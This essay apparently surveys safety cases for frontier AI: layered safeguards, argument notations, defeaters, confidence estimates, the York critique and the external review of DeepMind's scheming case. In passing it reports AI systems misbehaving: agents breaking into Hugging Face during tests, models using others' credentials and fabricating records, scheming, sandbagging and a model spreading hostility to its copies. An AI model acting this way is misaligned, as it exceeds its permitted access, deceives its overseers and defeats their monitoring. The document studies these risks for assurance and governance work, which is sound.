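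OpenAI relies on four layers: the model's alignment, limits on what it can reach, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If each layer failed in 10% of attempts and the failures were independent, all four would fail in 1 attempt in 10,000. But if 1% of attempts came from a model capable enough to defeat every layer, the combined failure rate would be at least 1 in 100. A developer that multiplies the rates therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent, for instance from tests in which a red team tries to beat all the layers in one attempt.

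It is also unclear how far evidence from one stage applies to the next. Internal use covers real work, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that it reflects researchers' workflows and may not predict what other users will see. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. In one study, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often one will fail.

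The company plans to make adversarial auditing a main source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents repeatedly change a model's tasks and environment to look for misbehaviour. The agents have already found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. The audits could find failures too rare to appear in ordinary use, but they don't show how often those failures would happen.

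Stage reviews also take time. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI accepts that its safety case process, which requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, will slow its releases. A review can end with the model staying at its current stage, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### When to reopen the case

Buhl and colleagues recommend that a developer maintain its safety case for as long as the system is in use. The developer would track measurements that support each claim and revise the case at regular intervals or after specific events, such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement in the model. For example, if the case assumes that refusals work 99% of the time, the developer should check how often they work after release.

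Checking whether a safeguard still works takes many tests when failures are rare. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and a new attack raises the rate to 2%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer would need about 1,200 harmful test requests, by the normal approximation. A team that sent 20 a day would take two months. Ordinary traffic can't replace these tests, because the developer doesn't know which harmful requests its filter missed. Automated red-teaming could send 1,200 requests in an hour, but the test would be useful only if they resembled those of current attackers.

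OpenAI warns that safety evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next, partly because newer models are better at recognising artificial tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman have proposed an industry-wide rule that builds on this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria at the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

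The limits would be based on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4. Perplexity is inexpensive to measure, and a developer is unlikely to understate a model's ability by accident when using it. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are difficult to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more dangerous without passing the limit, so perplexity could be one of several triggers for a new safety case.

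A change in the rules can also reopen a safety case when the model and its users stay the same. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that the policy covers scenarios in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A safety case written for one definition may therefore leave out harms that count under the other.

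Revising a long argument by hand after every change would be slow, and developers release new versions within weeks. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues, proposes partly automating the work with methods from self-driving cars. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check and links its claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements that must stay within set limits for the claims to hold. When a measurement crosses its limit, the software can identify the claims that no longer hold, and the developer revises that part of the case. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

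In the July incident, such a system might have linked the claim that the tests were isolated to a measurement of traffic leaving the test environment. The first unexpected connection would then have invalidated the argument for running with reduced safeguards. This would have worked only if someone had thought to write the assumption down and measure it.

Cârlan and colleagues stress that the initial argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks. An indicator showing that jailbreaks are getting easier can give the developer time to respond, but if one successful attack could cause a catastrophe, the first clear signal may be the catastrophe itself. The developer should therefore set limits for its indicators that would be crossed well before harm becomes likely, and decide in advance how it will respond when one is crossed, such as by restricting access within a day.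 Without an agreed response, staff would have to argue for withdrawing a popular product on the basis of a single measurement, and the company would have strong reasons to wait for more data.

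## Building and reviewing the argument

Test results and monitoring data become a safety case only when someone connects them to the claim that the system is safe. Cârlan and colleagues propose software that can mark a claim as broken when a measurement crosses its limit, but a person first has to work out which claims depend on that measurement. Researchers still disagree about how to write the argument down, how to find mistakes in it, how confident to be in its conclusion, and who should check it.

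### One small argument in two notations

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

Barrett and colleagues wrote a hypothetical argument that shows how they work. It extends the part of the cyber template about novel attacks, which a developer can't test for and so has to catch after release. The main claim is that the developer will detect any new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three smaller claims:

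- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case failing.

The evidence for the third claim is a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure. The table shows what each part of the argument is called in the two notations.

| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE |
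|---|---|---|
| The developer responds within seven days | Goal | Claim |
| Consider each step of the response in turn | Strategy | Argument |
| Staff leave no gaps between the steps | Assumption | Side-claim |
| Each step meets its own deadline | Sub-goals | Sub-claims |
| Report of the shutdown test | Solution | Evidence |

GSN also has boxes for context, such as a definition of "new type of attack" or a note that the model runs only on the developer's servers. In CAE, every argument is one of a few standard steps. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as in this example. Evidence incorporation links a claim to data. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess. For instance, the developer might show that no new type of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, and infer that an AI-enabled one won't either.

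The side-claims are the most useful part because a reviewer can use them to see where to object. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion has to dispute one of them or the evidence. The three deadlines add up to exactly seven days, so the main claim is false if staff wait over a weekend before starting to revise the safety case. The side-claim for the shutdown test is that the test resembled real conditions, and the one for the substitution is that AI-enabled attacks won't spread faster than past ones.

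Neither notation prevents bad reasoning. Barrett and colleagues warn about circular arguments and about words that change meaning, for example when "uplift" is defined more strictly near the top of the tree than near the bottom.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has the longer record. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in it. That doesn't show which notation suits frontier AI, which was still an open question for AISI in 2025. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same flawed argument in different notations and counting the flaws each team finds.

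### Phrasing the top-level claim

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised it as unusually explicit but found its top-level claim hard to assess.

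In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it was misaligned. Elsewhere in the paper, it claimed only that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. The diagram's claim would also cover accidents and misuse, which the evidence did not address.

The claim also left important terms undefined. DeepMind did not say how much harm counted as "severe", so the reviewers chose their own definition of over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to DeepMind's staff or to Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards.

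A clearer claim might be that if DeepMind's researchers use Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stated set of tools and monitors for the next four months, the chance that scheming causes a single incident costing over $1 billion is below a stated limit. This claim is longer and covers less, but a reviewer could tell what would make it false.

Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a related choice between a strong claim made with little confidence, such as "no cyber risk", and a weaker claim made with more confidence, such as "less than a 1% chance of losses above a stated amount". The weaker claim is usually more useful, because a decision-maker can compare the 1% with the risk they are willing to take. A developer who has some doubt but writes "no risk" leaves the remaining probability out of the document.

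### Finding and answering defeaters

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater, which the seven-day argument can illustrate:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Attackers sometimes exploit software flaws for months without anyone noticing, which counts against detecting every new type of attack within a day.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The staff who ran the shutdown test might have written the report on it themselves.
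- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The shutdown test may have worked because no money was at stake, and executives might hesitate to withdraw a popular product.

A developer's own staff are poorly placed to find weaknesses in its safety case, because they want to show that their system is safe. Barrett and colleagues propose that, as in a courtroom, the developer should argue as strongly as it can and others should try to refute it. The people who wrote the case would look for weaknesses first, then colleagues who hadn't worked on it, and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues describe a missile defence system whose outside reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch, partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

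Under Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues use, one unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim. The developer must refute it, change the system or the argument, or assess the risk and accept what remains as a residual doubt. This rule is hard to apply to dangers nobody has imagined. If the developer doubts that monitoring will catch a novel attack, it has to estimate how much harm the attack could do without knowing what the attack would be. In such cases, they suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing the attack.

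#### Estimating how likely a defeater is

Barrett and colleagues also tried using AI to estimate the probability that each defeater holds. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played experts such as economists and policy analysts, gave estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers, and revised their estimates for up to five rounds. The researchers first tested this method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found the AI panel better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened.

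This is weaker support than it sounds. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, the average rate at which the events happened, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell a likely defeater from an unlikely one. Fifty copies of one model also share the same blind spots, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

The panel considered eight defeaters to the cyber template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, that a scheming model resists fine-tuning, 19%. If these figures were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. If the defeaters were correlated, the chance could be higher, but no more than 27%, because one defeater alone had a 73% chance of holding. Barrett and colleagues expect a developer to fix most of these problems before relying on the argument,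 so the figures describe an unfinished template, but they show how far it was from being a safety case.

#### Recording defeaters and estimating what is missing

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it, and how badly it could damage the argument. The record is most useful when a developer dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can check why. In the seven-day argument, a developer might dismiss the worry about executives hesitating on the grounds that the model earns little money. If the card stated that assumption, staff would know to reopen the question when revenue grew.

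Two teams searching independently could provide an estimate of how many defeaters everyone has missed, which records can't show. If one team found 20 defeaters, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the usual estimate of the total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams would have found 25, leaving about 5 unfound. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the obvious problems, as they probably would, so the method is better for showing that a search is incomplete than that it is complete.

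### How sure is the developer?

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

However, they might all depend on one thing, such as a monitoring system. If the only way for any of them to be false was for that system to fail, they would all fail together, and the chance that all ten are true would be 95%. At the other extreme, if no two claims could be false at once, the ten doubts of 5% would add up to 50%. In general, if *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the developer's confidence in each claim, then

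1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ chance that all are true ≤ the smallest *p*.

A developer that is 95% sure of each of ten claims, but doesn't know how the claims are related, can only say that the probability that all ten are true is between 50% and 95%. To guarantee at least 95%, it would have to be 99.5% sure of each claim.

Assurance 2.0 uses both the product and the lower limit, which it calls the sum of doubts. The lower limit is the safer figure for a reviewer because it holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues state that both figures assume independence. It is often too low to be useful. For example, when Barrett and colleagues gave illustrative probabilities to the parts of the seven-day argument, the product was 20% and the lower limit was zero.

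These calculations have other odd results. If a developer replaces one claim it is 95% sure of with ten smaller claims it is 99% sure of, the product falls to about 90%, even if the longer argument is more careful. Assurance 2.0 lets users compensate by adjusting the result by hand, which makes it more subjective.

A second argument for the same claim, like a second safeguard, helps only if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Two independent arguments that are each 60% likely to hold give an 84% chance that at least one holds.

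#### Doubt in the argument can outweigh the risk it estimates

The chance that an argument holds is also different from the chance that a system is safe, because a harmless model can have a bad safety case. What matters for a decision is how dangerous the model might be if the argument is wrong. Let *c* be the developer's confidence in the argument, *r* the yearly risk if the argument is right, and *q* the yearly risk if it is wrong. The total risk is

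*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

If *r* is 1 in 10 million, *q* is 1 in 100 and *c* is 95%, the total is about 1 in 2,000. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To get the total down to 1 in 10 million, the developer would need to be at least 99.999% sure of the argument, even if *r* were zero. A safety case for a very low risk therefore needs either very high confidence in its argument or some reason to believe that the risk would be low even if the argument were wrong.

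#### Where the probabilities come from

No formula can supply the probabilities for the individual claims. Some are easy to estimate, such as the probability that a model scored below a threshold, which a developer can check. Others, such as the chance that executives will shut down a profitable model within a day, are guesses about how people will behave.

Barrett and colleagues suggest asking how much each piece of evidence changes the estimate. If reviewers were already 90% sure of a claim and a test raises that to 92%, the test added little, even though their confidence is high. Evidence that differs from what they already have usually adds more. For example, evidence from an unrelated source would support the one-day detection claim more than a second report from the same monitoring system.

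Practitioners in other industries are mostly sceptical about putting numbers on confidence. In a study cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative opinion of such methods and only one had a positive opinion. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, say that the absolute figures mean little and that developers should mainly use them to compare arguments or decide what to work on next.

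The method can therefore help a developer find the weakest part of its safety case, but a board can't rely on it to judge whether the case is good enough. It might become more reliable if developers checked their estimates against outcomes. Many smaller claims, such as that staff will respond to an alert within half an hour, turn out true or false during ordinary operation. If the claims a developer considered 95% likely turned out true about 80% of the time, reviewers would know to discount its other estimates.

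### The critique from safety engineering

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argued this in a March 2026 preprint. They quote papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, both of which introduce safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries. The York researchers argue that this record gives no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if AI developers don't carry over what those industries do.

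The York researchers mainly object that most AI safety cases cover only the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. They say AI developers instead argue that a model is safe because testing found no problems.

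The York researchers object to Goemans and colleagues' cyber template because it supports the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence and leaves out the argument in between. The seven-day argument that Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2025 supplies some of the missing steps, which matter because each one introduced new doubts. The York researchers also criticise a proposal from Hilton and colleagues at AISI to write a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage of development affect the others.

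#### The York researchers' worked example

The York researchers wrote their own example in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The argument covers two hazardous events: harmful output about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. A separate part of the diagram deals with confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

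For each event, the developer has to show that it controls the risk during development, at deployment and afterwards:

| Stage | Weapons-related output | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Filter the training data, then train the model to refuse | Use debate or similar training to make the model's reasoning more faithful, and examine its internals |
| Deployment | Give the model written rules, and limit access to verified users | Train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, and have another model monitor it |
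| After deployment | Monitor for harmful output | Monitor for unfaithful reasoning |

The example covers more of a model's life cycle than most AI safety cases and gives staff at each stage a claim to prove. But every result is a placeholder, such as "an X% decrease" in harmful output compared with earlier models. Even a large decrease wouldn't establish the top goal, since a persistent user could still get harmful answers.

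#### How AI researchers could reply

AI researchers could reply that engine designers can rely on development records because they know how a change to a blade affects its strength. AI developers don't understand training well enough to predict from their records whether a model will deceive anyone. They must learn most of what they know about a finished model by testing it, so a safety case that leans heavily on tests may simply reflect the evidence available. The York example relies on the same kind of evidence, including measurements of how often a model recognises a test.

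They could also say that the critique overstates the difference. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers in some industries write safety cases before building a system and update them throughout its life, and that safety cases could help AI developers decide whether to begin training. The York researchers acknowledge this but consider their discussion too brief.

This reply is convincing about evidence but less so about scope. A safety case for deployment would not have covered the July tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's later guidelines for training runs and its reviews at each stage of development are much closer to what the York researchers want. The York researchers also seem right to criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. A more capable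 model makes its developer's mistakes more dangerous, so evidence about the developer should matter more.

Feakins and colleagues expect that many quantitative methods will struggle with frontier AI and that formal proofs will have trouble with general-purpose neural networks. But developers can adopt other parts of the York approach now, such as keeping a log of hazards and naming the person responsible for each remaining risk.

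### Who decides what is good enough

Standards in other industries set how much evidence engineers need for a given danger. The car industry's ISO 26262, for example, bases this on how severe an accident would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and how well they can control it. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so developers decide for themselves. DeepMind did not say how it had judged these factors. The outside reviewers thought severity was high, exposure could be high if staff used the model across Google, and control was uncertain. They concluded that the safety case needed very strong evidence.

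In the UK, companies must often reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for AI, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the safeguard saves five lives a year on average, at $4 million per life. If it is 1 in 10,000, the safeguard saves one life every 20 years on average, at $400 million per life. The safeguard is probably worth it in the first case and probably not in the second, but nobody knows which figure applies to a frontier model.

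DeepMind has written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers accept that there is no consensus, but think the developer must still say what its own safety case covers. Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to decide together how much risk to accept. Whoever decides should set the limit before the tests, because a developer that sets it afterwards can choose one its model has already met.

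*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores companies' safety policies, found this kind of gap at one company. The company said it would ask outside experts for "input" as it deemed appropriate. The study scored this 25%, because the company had not said in advance what expertise the experts needed, and because giving input is weaker than checking that the safeguards are sufficient. The company scored 0% for proof that its safeguards would meet its own thresholds.

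### What reviewers need

The DeepMind review shows what outsiders can do with little help. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the team otherwise worked from published documents.

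The reviewers found that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked this ability in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They also pointed out that situational awareness makes a model a better assistant, so DeepMind would be working to improve an ability that its safety case required the model to lack.

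The reviewers conclude that the safety case had important gaps, but think these reflect the state of the field rather than problems peculiar to DeepMind. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to make a decision or published it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which may have been stricter than DeepMind intended.

Much of the value came early, when the team members first read the safety case separately and noticed many of the problems that the detailed work later confirmed. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. If the team had been working closely with DeepMind, it could have sent the case back and asked for the missing information before going further.

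Reviews need to be fast because AI companies release models quickly. The same six people working full-time would have needed about three weeks for this one round of comments, and the developer would then need time to reply. Reviewers could save time by joining during development, though they become less independent the more they help write the argument.

Reviewers also need better access to information. The team recommends that developers give them a description of the system and its tools, the people who will use it, the oversight in place, the hazards the developer considered, and the parts of the case it thinks are weakest. If some evidence is confidential, the developer should at least say that it exists and explain its role in the case, and show it to trusted reviewers if possible.

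Companies and regulators also need to know how well their reviewers find errors. They could test this by planting errors in a safety case, as researchers plant flaws in models to test alignment audits. If a team found seven of ten planted errors and then found nothing wrong with a real safety case, that would be useful but far from conclusive evidence that the case was sound.

### Arguing the opposite side

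A reviewer can also write a risk case against the system. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators consider risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, has already considered and rejected risk cases. They also argue that using both misunderstands the idea, because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

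This is a good reason to keep safety cases, but a weaker objection to using the two together. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did something similar when they wrote three counter-cases, following guidance that Bloomfield and others wrote for safety engineers in 2020, so arguing the other side is already part of established practice. However, the reviewers set out to show that DeepMind's argument was inadequate, which is easier than showing that the model was dangerous.

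In their first counter-case, they argued that the tests could not show that the model lacked the abilities in question, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. In the second, they disputed the reliance on human oversight, since AI systems can produce more work than people can check and many copies of a system may make the same mistake. In the third, they argued that testing a product isn't enough without evidence that the organisation behind it works safely.

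They also looked for examples that contradicted DeepMind's assumptions. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. But two software failures caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses of perhaps $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send over four million orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million.

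CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage, a possibility DeepMind's argument had not allowed for. Because both were accidents, they don't show how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose.

The developer should have to treat each point in a risk case as a defeater of the safety case, and either answer it or accept the risk in writing. This would be more useful than giving executives two persuasive documents to weigh against each other, because people can write an alarming argument about almost any powerful system.

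### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A sound, well-reviewed safety case can still fail if the person who approves the model doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but companies are now under pressure to decide quickly, and AI can write a coherent one that nobody at the company fully understands.

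One proposal is for decision-makers to show that they understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why they are making this decision rather than another. The fourth matters because someone can fully understand a public release of a model without considering whether to release it only to a small group.

The proposal has two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, extends the safety case to cover how its simplifications could mislead and whether it fits with what is known elsewhere. In the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide and gives evidence for that claim. They should be able to explain the argument in their own words, trace its reasoning, predict what would change if a piece of evidence proved wrong, challenge the argument, and say how they would revise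 it.

Nobody can understand all of a complex system, so in the statement the person separates what they understand directly from what they take on trust, and gives reasons for that trust. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive who doesn't know how a test works, but knows what its result means and why it is reliable, may be able to decide. If the executive doesn't understand an assumption that the whole argument depends on, they need to learn more, find good grounds to trust someone who does understand it, or not decide. To test their understanding, they might have to defend the safety case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

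#### Trying it on a robot company

The researchers tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, playing the roles themselves. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people. It wants an AI coding agent to write some of its product code, and has to consider whether the agent might scheme. The researchers found that working out what they did and didn't understand led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision. They also applied the method to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to test it under much greater uncertainty.

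These trials show that people can fill in the documents and find them useful, but not that the method identifies executives who don't understand a safety case, because the researchers haven't yet tried their tests of understanding on anyone. The people who developed the method also judged the results. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on the DeepMind review too, and all of this work uses Assurance 2.0, so its success is not independent evidence that other teams should adopt Assurance 2.0.

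Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' most practical finding is about companies like RobotCorp that build a frontier model into their own products. Such a company needs to know what it can rely on the model to do, and under what conditions, so that it can write its own safety case about the remaining risks, such as whether its engineers would catch malicious code. The researchers call what the company needs a component safety case, and say that frontier AI developers don't currently provide one.

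The researchers started from DeepMind's scheming case, the closest available, when building RobotCorp's. But DeepMind's case covers use inside Google and relies on Google's oversight of its staff, which RobotCorp doesn't have. RobotCorp's case also had to address code in robots the company had already shipped, because taking the agent offline within seven days would not remove that code.

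## Which gap to close first

RobotCorp's safety case could fall short for several reasons. Nobody can predict how its coding agent will behave in new situations, its engineers may make weak arguments, its safeguards may not work, and no AI developer has written the component safety case it needs. Researchers disagree about which of these gaps matters most, and some think safety cases are the wrong goal for now.

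A collection of expert replies, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, brings several of these views together. Its compiler emailed researchers who work on safety cases and quotes replies from two of them, an anonymous expert and Joshua Clymer, first author of the 2024 paper that sorts safety arguments into four kinds. The other views, including those of Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, come from work they had already published. The compiler doesn't say how many people received the questions, so the collection shows what the arguments are but not how many researchers accept each one. The two who replied disagreed about priorities. The anonymous expert thought AI governance researchers should probably focus on safety cases, while Clymer preferred to start with reports of observed risk.

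### Basic science

Lucas Teixeira and colleagues put basic science first in *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* (2024). They say progress on safety cases is "bottlenecked by the absence of a mature basic science", and compare AI with nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers of new reactors to show that the theoretical frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. A published guide sets out the methods and assumptions they may use.

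As a simplified example, suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators fail one time in 100, and its last cooling system fails one time in 50. Core damage by this route would happen about once in 50,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all such routes and compare the total with the limit.

An AI developer could draw a similar tree for sabotage, in which a model tries to do harm, the monitor misses it and staff don't notice. But the developer couldn't estimate how often the model would try. AISI's and OpenAI's simulations pointed in opposite directions for GPT-6 Astra, and no theory predicts the rate in a third setting.

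However, much of a reactor calculation depends on records of how often parts fail, and some AI failure rates can also be measured without a theory. For example, Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare answers rely only on a statistical regularity. These forecasts hold only when future queries resemble the test queries, so theory matters most for unfamiliar situations and for misbehaviour that occurs only when a model has a rare opportunity.

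Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues use, includes a tool that links a system's reliability to the probability that it has no faults. This tool shows what a good theory of training could add to testing. Passing 1,000 tests without a failure still allows for about 3,000 failures in a million uses. If a theory of training justified 99% confidence that a model had no disposition to sabotage, the chance of any sabotage would be at most 1%, however often people used the model.

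No current theory justifies such a figure, and the call for basic science doesn't identify one that might. Teixeira and colleagues want scientists to choose fundamental questions with a future safety case in mind, much as Louis Pasteur studied microorganisms partly to solve public health problems. They left the details of those safety cases to later work. AISI's debate sketch is the clearest attempt to supply them, since each gap in one argument becomes a question for specialists.

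### Assurance method

Good science wouldn't help much if developers left its results out of the safety argument or applied them to the wrong system. This worries Feakins and colleagues, York safety engineers who think AI developers have adopted the safety case without the practices that earned its reputation. The danger is what engineers call "paper safety", in which the document is only a formality for approving a decision.

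The best evidence for this diagnosis is that no scientific advance was needed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in or the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers. Logging safety assumptions and making a named person responsible for checking each one might have caught both.

But the methods the York researchers want to import mostly deal with accidents, whereas an attacker or a scheming model might wait to act until nobody is inspecting the system. Feakins and colleagues themselves point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate, and that moving from one to the other is difficult. Buhl and colleagues add that frontier AI is opaque and that its parts interact, so engineers can't analyse them separately. Even with a better method, some numbers would still be missing, as the placeholders in the York example show.

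Part of the method gap is a lack of standards. In other industries, engineers derive a system's specific safety requirements from regulations and industry standards, but frontier AI has few of either. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. If it sets requirements that outsiders can check, developers will no longer each have to invent their own.

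### Safeguards and alignment

The argument for working on safeguards and alignment first is that an honest, well-written safety case for a dangerous model should fail. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases for advanced systems may require breakthroughs in the science of AI safety.

The evidence that safeguards are inadequate is strong. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved too badly in tests for OpenAI to release it. Three weeks after the company resumed frontier training with tighter controls, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies' written policies also tend to promise future mitigations instead of specifying them in advance.

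Better safeguards don't always make a better safety case. The lowest risk a developer can justifiably claim is roughly the larger of the true risk and the smallest risk its evidence can rule out. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, but the evidence can only rule out risks above 1 in 100. Making the model ten times safer would prevent 90% of the expected harm, but the developer still couldn't claim a lower risk. If the evidence could instead rule out risks above 1 in a million, only better safeguards would improve the case.

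People who mainly want to reduce harm therefore have a good reason to work on safeguards first, even if nobody can yet prove the benefit. They still need measurement to choose between safeguards, and measurement gets harder as safeguards improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new safeguard halves a 1% failure rate, researchers would need to test the old and new safeguards about 4,700 times each. If the failure rate started at 0.01%, they would need about 470,000 tests of each.

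### Writing and publishing

Clymer thinks that developers can already build comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them takes more work than it is worth. He thinks the main ways to get more of them are to persuade companies to publish, or to join a company and help write them. He expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking.

Clymer gives an example from his own work. A model might very rarely become hostile in a way no test reveals, and then share the argument that made it hostile with every other copy. This led him to think developers may need a variety of models with different flaws, so that one bad argument can't make them all hostile.

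His main evidence that comprehensive cases are possible concerns misuse. Anthropic's safeguards held up well against thousands of hours of attacks by fairly skilled contractors, and the company can watch black markets for jailbreaks and fix those it finds.

Red teaming a classifier doesn't reveal whether it runs on all traffic, however, and Anthropic's classifier didn't. DeepMind's scheming case was unusually explicit, yet outside reviewers still found important gaps in it. The work of writing a safety case may not be the obstacle either. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. Even if writing a case took ten times as long, just over three person-years of work would cost little compared with a frontier model. Companies may instead see little reward in publishing an argument that critics can attack.

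Clymer's claim also doesn't extend to systems far more capable than people, for which he expects no high assurance soon. He does think that, given a couple of years of careful research, developers could become more than 90% confident that such a system is safe by using a chain of deference arguments:

1. The developer tests a first model on some tasks and finds that it behaves safely.
2. A science of generalisation shows that this behaviour will carry over to a wider set of tasks, provided the model isn't deliberately gaming the tests.
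3. Those tasks include building a second model and judging which tasks it can be trusted with.
4. The second model does the same for a third, and so on.

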